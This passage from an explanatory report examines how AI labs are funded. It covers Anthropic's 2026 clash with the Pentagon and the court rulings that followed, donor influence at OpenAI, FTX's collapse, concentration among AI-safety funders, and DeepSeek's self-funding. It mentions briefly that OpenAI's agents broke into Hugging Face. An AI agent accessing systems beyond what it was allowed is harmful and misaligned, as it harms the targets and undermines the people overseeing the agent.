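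Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. He said that if it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to force it to comply.

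Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed.

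### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

Anthropic's rivals had already made its refusal less effective. Hegseth told Anthropic in their meeting that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. His January memorandum required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, and xAI accepted that standard for classified work in February.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits. The passages OpenAI published allowed use for all lawful purposes but barred its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement.

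The weapons clause is weaker than the one Anthropic wanted because it depends on the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can change. But OpenAI also said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and involve employees with security clearances. If it does, OpenAI may learn more about how the Pentagon uses its models than Anthropic could. Anthropic had a firmer promise but no way to see whether the Pentagon kept it. In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater".

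### The price of refusing

The contract itself was small. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion in February 2026, so even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount in one year, it would have supplied at most

$200 million / $14 billion = 1.4%

of that revenue. Over the two years of the agreement, the average would be 0.7%. Anthropic's dependence on the contract was lower still, since other customers would have bought some of the computing capacity it freed.

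Hegseth's declaration threatened much more of Anthropic's revenue than the contract alone. Many large companies sell to the military, and under his order they would have had to choose between the Pentagon and Claude. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they took full effect. If that means at least $2 billion, the threatened loss was at least ten times the contract's value and about 14% of annualized revenue.

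Anthropic had a reason to make the harm look large, but the government did not rebut the estimate. Resource dependence theory helps explain the gap, because the government could affect other companies' payments to Anthropic as well as its own.

Other labs will have noticed. Suppose a lab earns $100 million a year from a military client and would lose $2 billion if the government blacklisted it. If p is the chance of being blacklisted for a refusal, the expected cost of refusing in the first year is:

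$100 million + p × $2 billion

Before 2026, a lab might have estimated p at near zero. At 5%, the threat adds as much to the expected cost as the contract is worth, and at 50% the expected cost is $1.1 billion. A lab could therefore give in to a client that provides less than 1% of its revenue.

Refusing can also bring in customers. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the weekend after the break, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing fast. The government argued that the company's rising valuation showed it had not suffered much. The court answered that the measures had been blocked since March, so Anthropic's success did not show what effect they would have had.

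### Two courts and two laws

The litigation continued after Anthropic won in August 2026 because Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The Pentagon told the appeals court in September that the August ruling did not help Anthropic there because the designations were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

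| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | August 27, mostly for Anthropic | September 25, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| View of the Pentagon's motive | Retaliation for public criticism | Reasonable concern about security |
| Practical effect | Blocks Trump's ban across agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it |

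In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memorandum, complaining that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press and warning that it might disable Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that the company can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version. Lin doubted that officials believed this, since they had wanted to keep buying Claude. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

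The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, was more deferential. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation, contrasting a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" with interference in military supplies during a war. In September it upheld the designation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorized work. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

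The judges disagreed mainly about whether a supply chain risk requires bad intent. The law mentions sabotage and malicious functions, but it also covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillful control, whatever the motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deceptive acts by "nefarious actors". She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies and supported Anthropic in court, so it has an interest in Henderson's narrower reading.

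The broader reading could affect safety research as well as contracts. Training a model to refuse certain requests is a standard safety method, but it also limits what a client can do with the model. A lab with military customers might now hesitate to work on refusals in areas the Pentagon cares about, or might keep that work out of the models it sells to the government. Nobody has yet shown that a lab has done this. But 38 employees of major AI companies told the district court that the government's actions threatened to discourage professional debate about the risks of AI.

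On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The company argued that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

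For now, a lab that refuses the Pentagon's terms can lose its military work, including sales through contractors, but the August ruling protects its other business. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%. A lab that refuses therefore still risks losing more than the value of one contract, though less than it appeared to risk in February.

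### The case for letting elected officials decide

The government argues that voters choose the people who command the armed forces but not the heads of AI companies, so elected officials should decide whether the military needs a legal use of AI. A missile supplier, by comparison, does not choose the targets. On this view, an AI company with different politics could impose very different limits, and a military with five suppliers might have to follow five sets of private rules.

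A military also has to know that its tools will work. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits only if the Pentagon called to ask at the time, which would be a serious problem if missiles were on the way. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that a critical supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses.

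These are good arguments against giving a company a veto in the middle of an operation. They are weaker against a limit that both sides know about before they sign, because the Pentagon can plan around it or buy from someone else. Anthropic also based its restriction on weapons partly on knowledge of its product. An engine maker isn't making defense policy when it warns that its engine will fail above a certain altitude. The restriction on surveillance is harder to defend this way, because Amodei mainly objected that the law allows too much, and legislators are normally the ones who change the law.

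But in secret programs, the executive branch's own lawyers often decide what is "lawful", and courts may not review their decisions for years, if ever. The standard can therefore change without voters' approval. Congress is elected too, and it could settle both questions by openly banning or authorizing these uses. Every supplier would then face the same limits, so no lab would lose a contract to a less cautious rival by insisting on them.

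Someone can fully accept the government's view of who should decide and still think the punishment went too far. The Pentagon could have ended its contract with Anthropic and bought from OpenAI, as it was about to do. It could have kept control of its own operations without threatening Anthropic's sales to private companies.

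## Philanthropy

Donors have much less power over a lab than the Pentagon does. They can't blacklist it, and they usually can't take back a gift. They have the most influence before they pay, when they choose whom to fund and on what terms. After that they can refuse to renew, and a few also negotiate a board seat.

Resolution, a new organization that studies how to make AI reliably do what people intend, has a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs, not on what its researchers find.

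A gift like this lets researchers work for years on a question that no customer would pay to answer. But Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. A company with a million subscribers can ignore any one of them, whereas Resolution's managers have to consider what a few people at one foundation will think of their work, even if those people never ask for anything.

### OpenAI outgrows its donors

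OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015 and announced $1 billion in pledges. Emails it later published show that Elon Musk, one of its founders, suggested this figure because a smaller one would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, is a little over an eighth of the pledges.

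At first, donations were enough. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses. But that year its leaders concluded that they would eventually need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, and they did not expect donors to provide it. They were right about the cost of building the strongest models. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's operating costs were about $20.9 billion, so $135 million would have covered about 14 hours, and the full $1 billion less than five days. A smaller lab that did not try to build the strongest models could have relied on donations for much longer.

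In March 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, about seven times what donors had given.

OpenAI's nonprofit board kept its legal control, but its practical power had shrunk. When it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Many of them had a financial stake in the company and were about to sell part of it at a high price. The board could not have replaced the staff or Microsoft's computing power.

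In October 2025 OpenAI turned the company into a public benefit corporation and replaced the caps with ordinary shares. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the nonprofit's stake at about 26% and Microsoft's at 27%. Other investors and employees own the rest.

Whether the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gained from this exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps added up to C and the company's total value is V. Under the old rules the nonprofit would have received V − C, and now it has 0.26V. The old rules would pay more only if:

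V − C > 0.26V, or V > 1.35C

If the caps had totaled $1 trillion, the foundation would do better with its shares than under the caps until OpenAI was worth $1.35 trillion. At $5 trillion, its shares would be worth $1.3 trillion, compared with the $4 trillion it would have had under the caps. OpenAI did not publish the total of the caps, and these figures exclude a warrant that may give the foundation more shares later. The caps would have mattered most if AI became profitable enough to take over much of the economy, which is the case OpenAI's founders had in mind when they promised to share the benefits.

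### A board seat for $30 million

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made the best-documented attempt to influence a lab through a gift. Its *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. The foundation received no shares, but its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee safety and governance work with another member. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, policy analysis and high-quality basic research.

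Open Philanthropy expected its partnership with OpenAI to do more good than the money. It thought the lab might become extremely important if powerful AI arrived within 20 years, and wanted a relationship with it before that happened. Open Philanthropy also tries not to supply too much of any organization's budget, because the grantee may become "accountable primarily to us". The funder must then choose between giving advice that may be distorting and leaving the grantee with almost no accountability.

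The same page disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties created a conflict of interest, whether or not they affected the decision. They may also have given the foundation better information about OpenAI than a stranger could get.

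According to Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, the foundation generally stopped publishing ties between its staff and grantees in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect both groups' privacy. That concern is reasonable, but AI safety was a small field in which many people knew each other, so outsiders lost a useful way to check how the foundation chose grantees.

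It is hard to tell what the seat achieved. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman treated the grant as the price of influence. A participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* disagreed, recalling that Altman had invited the foundation to join and would not have minded a refusal. According to another comment there, any board member's effect is hard to show because nobody can see what the board would have done without them.

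Any influence Open Philanthropy gained from its $30 million grant to OpenAI probably faded quickly. The grant provided $10 million a year, nearly a third of OpenAI's expenses in 2017, judging by its cloud bill. In 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion, about 33 times the whole grant. Holden Karnofsky, who had joined OpenAI's board as part of the grant, left it in 2021, after Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues had left OpenAI to start Anthropic.

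### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 to hold it to its original purpose. By then he also owned a competing lab, xAI. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI, first through a sponsoring charity and later through donor-advised funds, where donors recommend gifts but no longer own the money. According to the court order published by FindLaw, the funds had told him he would lose control of the assets.

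The case depended largely on whether his gifts had created a charitable trust, which would legally bind OpenAI to use them for a stated purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was inclined to block OpenAI's restructuring if the gifts had created such a trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told the magazine that without a binding contract, a donor can't stop a nonprofit from becoming a business.

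In January 2026 the judge let Musk's case against OpenAI go to trial. Musk said he had donated on the conditions that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. The judge called the evidence unclear but ruled that he could still sue even though he had donated through an intermediary, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

On May 18, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury decided that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. It found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The judge accepted the verdict. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) notes that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, and that Musk's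 lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The verdict therefore leaves open whether a donor can stop a nonprofit lab from turning into a company. Its lesson for donors is to put their conditions in writing and to act as soon as a lab breaks them. A right to a refund would not be enough, because returning $38 million would cost OpenAI about 0.003% of the $1.25 trillion valuation it was seeking. A donor would need a contract that let a court block the conversion.

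Public officials had more success than Musk. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, could have opposed the 2025 restructuring but let it proceed in return for safety conditions.

### When the donor fails

Even a reliable donor can run out of money, and some donors turn out never to have owned the money they promised. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. FTX and Bankman-Fried's associates had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organizations, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. Anthropic received $500 million of this as an investment, leaving about $30 million for all the others.

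Much of the rest came from the FTX Future Fund, which had opened that February and set aside $30 million for AI safety. Awesome Capital's *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) describes researchers who never received their promised grants and others who were trying to return the money before a court ordered them to. A doctoral student at Cambridge had to give up his studies, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Under US bankruptcy law, FTX's administrators could try to recover payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, and in some cases in the two years before it. Grantees who had already spent the money on salaries did not know whether they would have to repay it.

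FTX's collapse hurt Anthropic much less because the company had sold shares rather than relying on promised yearly grants. Anthropic kept the $500 million from the sale, and FTX's administrators sold the shares to other investors in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried's shares carried no votes, so his disgrace did not leave Anthropic with a hostile voting shareholder.

Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees* invited people who had lost Future Fund money to apply for help. Open Philanthropy later spent $753,162 on career changes for some of those affected. This was generous, but it left the recipients dependent on another large donor.

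### How concentrated the funding is now

Coefficient Giving has rapidly increased its funding for technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

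The forum digest *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates how much the main funders give. It counts Coefficient's 2025 grants slightly differently, putting them at $400 million. The shares below are based on the sum of its estimates, excluding two small funds that together have about $13 million a year.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 74% | $1,000m | 56% |
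| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | 11% | $350m | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250m | 14% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | 6% | $100m | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $30m | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | 2% | $20m | 1% |
| Others | $6m | 1% | $30m | 2% |

Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's share. Dividing one by that sum gives the number of equal-sized funders that would be just as concentrated, which is about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026. The estimates are rough, and some money appears twice because these funders also give to each other.

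A few families supply most of the philanthropic money. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Coefficient's main funders, and Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Longview advises several donors, so its growth probably adds some independent judgment. But much of the apparent diversification comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares.

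A grantee with several funders is more financially secure. The research group FAR.AI secured more than $30 million in 2025, and its supporters include Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). It could survive losing one of them, though all three are among the few funders that other groups also apply to.

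### Donors who own AI companies

Moskovitz was also one of Anthropic's first investors. He and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so they would not profit personally, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. Moskovitz told the newspaper that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

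Donating AI shares to a foundation removes the donor's hope of personal gain but not the whole conflict of interest. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion in AI shares and gives away 5% of their value each year, or $500 million. If one of its grantees publishes a finding that lowers the share price by 20%, next year's grants fall to $400 million. Nobody at the foundation loses their own money, but there is less for the projects it supports.

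Coefficient has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Coefficient's main funders had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Nobody has shown that this affected the investigation, and Redwood had good reasons to take it on. But a funder tied to one lab might be more comfortable with criticism of its rival than with evidence that all such companies should stop.

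Much more of this money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. If the share price halved, a founder with $10 billion in shares who keeps that promise would personally lose $1 billion, and the causes they support would lose $4 billion. The promise would make a selfish founder care less about the share price, but it would make no difference to one who values those causes as much as their own wealth.

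The company has made a pledge too. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a fund that would start with 5% of its shares if stockholders approved. The board may add 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. At a valuation of $2 trillion, 5% would be worth around $100 billion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). If $2 trillion were the baseline and the company grew to $3 trillion, the fund could have 7%, or $210 billion. The fund's value would more than double while the company's grew by half, so people who care about the fund would have a stronger reason to want growth than ordinary shareholders do.

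Anthropic will own the fund outright and has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving. It has mentioned large donations to nonprofits as one possible use. If some of those nonprofits evaluate Anthropic's models, they would have the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat whose clients paid them.

The OpenAI Foundation has a similar problem, and its wealth is also hard to spend. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* notes that most of the foundation's value existed only on paper when it made a first round of grants worth $40.5 million. Don Howard, who heads another foundation, called the sum "an embarrassingly small amount". The OpenAI Foundation has since given more and plans to give $1 billion in 2026 across all its causes.

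*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Only part of this would go to AI safety. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

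Donors could sell their AI shares and buy non-AI shares, which is easier once a company is listed. A decent argument against selling is that AI shares will probably rise most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety research will be most urgent. A commenter on *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) suggests that the reverse also holds, and that safety money might matter less if AI companies crashed. But researchers would still lose their salaries in a crash, as they did after FTX, and donors who kept their shares would still have the conflict of interest.

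### Did one funder narrow the field?

Critics worry that a dominant funder's preferences set the field's research agenda, and there is some evidence of this for 2024. Longterm Wiki cites an analysis of $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had recorded for that year. The analysis found that 68% of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which are tests of what models can do. Open Philanthropy had asked for proposals on such tests in late 2023.

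The true share is less certain. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives total technical safety funding for 2024 as $46 million, so the analysis missed $18 million. Tests' share was between about 41%, if none of the missing money went to them, and 80%, if all of it did. Even 41% is high for one kind of research, but most companies and governments were only starting to test for dangerous abilities, so the foundation may have been filling a gap. In 2025 it asked for proposals in several research areas and made more than 200 technical grants totaling $157 million.

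A funder can also shape a field through the training it funds. In 2019 the foundation gave $250,000 to the project that became MATS, which now trains several groups of around 100 researchers each year. MATS reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, some of them at the largest labs. If its mentors share certain assumptions, those assumptions will spread even if no one at the foundation asks for that.

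In his letter, Berger warns against the "strategic funder" trap of treating grantees almost like subcontractors. Coefficient has also sped up its decisions, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. A single skeptic is therefore less able to block an unusual idea. But when so few people examine each grant, they may be less likely to notice an assumption they share.

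Coefficient's defenders can point out that the field barely existed when Coefficient began funding it in 2015. Companies had little reason to fund research on dangers from AI that nobody had built yet, and governments offered little money. Without Coefficient, there would probably have been much less research, not a more balanced mix. Kevles defended military funding of physics on similar grounds, and the argument is stronger here because there was so little for the new money to displace.

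The defense weakens as other funders arrive. The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), brings together governments, donors and companies including Anthropic. According to AISI, the project's total support has reached £27 million. That is very small compared with Coefficient's budget, but different people choose which projects to fund.

Dividing grant decisions among more people may matter more than adding money. The nonprofit Manifund gives budgets to individuals who make grants on their own judgment. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how four of them gave $143,000 in 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group that has since merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant. Manifund was raising money when it wrote this account, and it chose its successes as examples. Many of its best grantmakers have also been lab employees, so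 this approach spreads decisions more widely without making them independent of the labs.

### Would companies have paid anyway?

If a donor pays for safety work that a lab would have done itself, the lab can spend what it saves on something else. The earlier computing example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the lab has 100 units of computing power and donors pay for d units of safety work that is just as useful to it as its own. It now chooses x, its product work, to maximize:

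r√x + s√(100 − x + d)

The best total amount of safety work, including the donated part, is:

s² / (r² + s²) × (100 + d)

With r = 3 and s = 1, the lab does 10 units of safety work without donations. If donors add 10 units, the best total is 11, so the lab cuts its own safety work from 10 units to 1. In effect, 9 of the 10 donated units pay for product development.

Real labs would respond less precisely. Outside research is rarely a perfect substitute for their own, and some of it adds to their work by revealing flaws they have to fix. Studies of government research funding are also mixed. In a 2000 review, Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole found that about a third of 33 studies suggested public money had replaced private spending. Nobody has made a comparable estimate for donations to AI safety.

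The effect should be largest where safety research also has a strong commercial benefit, such as work that stops AI agents from leaking a customer's files. If the lab would never have done the work, as with research on how to verify a treaty that limits AI, it has nothing to cut and all ten donated units are new. A lab's commercial incentives can change, however. After the Hugging Face break-in, labs had more commercial reason to pay for controls on their own agents, so a grant for such controls that was worthwhile in 2025 might now mostly save them money.

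Some donors take the argument further and worry about work that prevents small, visible accidents, because those accidents might persuade governments to act before a larger one happens. Relying on this is risky, since the accidents harm people and governments might not respond well. The argument better supports publicizing accidents than letting them happen.

Grants can also displace safety work at AI labs by funding researchers to leave. Coefficient encourages lab employees to leave and start their own projects, and Berger says some of the people it tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at a big AI company. If the lab can't replace a researcher who leaves, the grant has partly moved safety work instead of adding to it. The grant may still be worthwhile, since a researcher outside the lab can choose a question with no commercial value and publish an answer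 the lab would have kept private.

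## Trading profits and other self-funding

A self-funded lab runs on its owner's wealth or profits from another business, without outside investors, donors or clients. Its owner therefore doesn't need to persuade a donor that the research is worthwhile. Google funded DeepMind in much the same way, from its advertising profits. The purest example among the big AI labs was DeepSeek, which relied on a Chinese hedge fund firm for funding until June 2026.

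A hedge fund firm earns fees for investing money. It can spend part of that income on research, and its owners can take whatever is left after staff, taxes and running costs as profit. Quantitative funds, which use computer programs to choose their trades, are well placed to fund AI because they already employ mathematicians and programmers and own powerful computers.

### The coverage ratio

How long an owner can keep paying depends mainly on the coverage ratio:

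owner's yearly surplus / lab's yearly research cost

A surplus of $700 million covers a $500 million research budget with $200 million left over, which leaves some room for a bad year. If the budget were $5 billion, the owner would have to find another $4.3 billion every year.

The $700 million is close to an outside estimate of the fees earned by High-Flyer, the firm behind DeepSeek. High-Flyer's funds returned an average of 56.6% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek founder Liang’s funds surge 57% as China quants boom* (2026). Li Minghong, who works at another Chinese fund, estimated that the firm could have earned more than $700 million in fees. Those fees are revenue, so the surplus must have been smaller, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, owns most, but not all, of High-Flyer.

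Trading income also varies a lot. Li assumed that High-Flyer charges 1% of the money it manages plus 20% of any gains. Since it manages over 70 billion yuan, the 1% fee would bring in about 700 million yuan, or $100 million, and the rest of its income would come from gains. If the funds broke even one year, the coverage ratio for a lab that costs $500 million a year would fall from 1.4 to 0.2.

An owner with savings can keep going for a while with a ratio below 1. The savings last for this many years:

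savings / (research cost − surplus)

An owner with $3 billion in savings and a yearly surplus of $700 million could support a lab for ten years if it spends $1 billion a year, but for only about eight months if it spends $5 billion a year.

### High-Flyer's early chips

High-Flyer started in 2015 and was managing more than 100 billion yuan in 2021. *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023) describes how it spent some of its income on computers. An AI company that High-Flyer founded in 2019 built a cluster of 1,100 graphics processors, the chips that labs use to train AI, for about 200 million yuan. In 2021 it spent 1 billion yuan on a second cluster, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A firm managing 100 billion yuan at a 1% annual fee would earn 1 billion yuan a year, the cost of the second cluster, before taking any share of the gains.

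Liang told 于 that investing alone would have required only a few of these chips, and that he was mostly curious about what AI could do. He compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and is eager to play. An outside investor would probably have objected, but the purchase became an advantage after the US government restricted sales of A100s to China in 2022. By the next year, no more than five Chinese companies were thought to have over 10,000 graphics processors, and even a better-funded rival could not easily buy that many.

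Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023 and talked to possible funders. He found that venture capitalists wanted products quickly and would eventually need to sell their stakes, which did not suit a lab that put research first. DeepSeek started without investors partly because Liang did not expect acceptable terms. He admitted that he probably couldn't give a commercial reason for the work, because basic research earns so little for what it costs.

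By July 2024 he sounded more confident. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said, "Money has never been the problem for us", and that the problem was restrictions on advanced chips. He said the company was not building many products because the technology was still changing too fast and other companies could build applications on DeepSeek's models.

### What the freedom produced

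DeepSeek's researchers have unusual control over their own work, according to minutes of a 2026 investor meeting leaked that July. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the company tries to limit assigned tasks to half of researchers' time. They can spend the rest on whatever interests them, if there is enough computing power. In Aghion and colleagues' model, a firm can't credibly promise this kind of freedom. Liang's promise was easier to believe while DeepSeek had no outside shareholders waiting for a profit.

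One researcher's personal interest led to a method called multi-head latent attention. Language models store intermediate results as they process text, which takes a lot of memory. The researcher thought of a way to store them more compactly, and DeepSeek formed a team that spent months getting it to work. The method cut memory use to 5–13% of the usual amount. Together with another change that activates only part of the model at a time, it let DeepSeek price its V2 model in May 2024 at about one-seventieth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4 Turbo. Several larger Chinese companies soon cut their prices too.

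DeepSeek published the method and released the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone could run or modify it. It did the same with R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025, and with V4 in April 2026. In the interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that the company lost nothing by publishing and that researchers take pride in seeing others build on their work. Openness therefore helped him recruit. Chinese labs with outside investors, such as Moonshot and Z.ai, have also released their weights, so openness does not require self-funding.

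DeepSeek's neglect of products is more distinctive. According to the leaked minutes, it considered shutting down its consumer services in 2025 because it put so little effort into them. The Information put its revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at $70.7 million, which OpenAI took in about every 16 hours during the third quarter. A lab that had to cover its costs from its own revenue could not have given sales so little attention.

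Caixin's *How China’s Quant Funds Became AI Incubators* (2025) reports that, besides High-Flyer, the Chinese fund firms Ubiquant and Renaissance Era were investing in AI, and that Ubiquant's researchers said they had reproduced R1. Neither firm has produced a lab as prominent as DeepSeek, which suggests that Liang's ambitions mattered as much as his money.

### Outside investors arrive

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026, after three years in which High-Flyer had paid for everything, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. It raised over 50 billion yuan, or about $7.4 billion, more than ten times High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025. A Chinese report translated by Sinocism (2026) lists the main contributions:

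| Investor | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent, an internet company | 10 |
| CATL, a battery maker | 5 |
| NetEase, an internet company | 3 |
| JD.com, an online retailer | 3 |
| IDG Capital, an investment firm | 3 |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that the round valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion yuan. Outsiders therefore paid some 30 billion yuan for roughly 7% of the company.

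The investors got very little power in return. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) reports that they invested through a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and no right to sell for five years. The one exception was the state fund, which invested directly and kept its votes, but 1 billion yuan would buy only about 0.25% of DeepSeek. The Chinese government has more effective ways to influence the company, including the travel limits it has placed on DeepSeek's staff.

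Liang also told investors beforehand not to expect quick profits. According to Jiang's source, he said that DeepSeek wanted to do only what would make its models more intelligent. Investors who dislike this can do little about it for now except refuse to supply more money.

The Information linked the funding round to Liang's alarm at Anthropic's Mythos model, while Sinocism's translated report cites faster releases, higher spending on computing and growing commercial pressure. The report also says the deal broke Liang's earlier rule of "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization".

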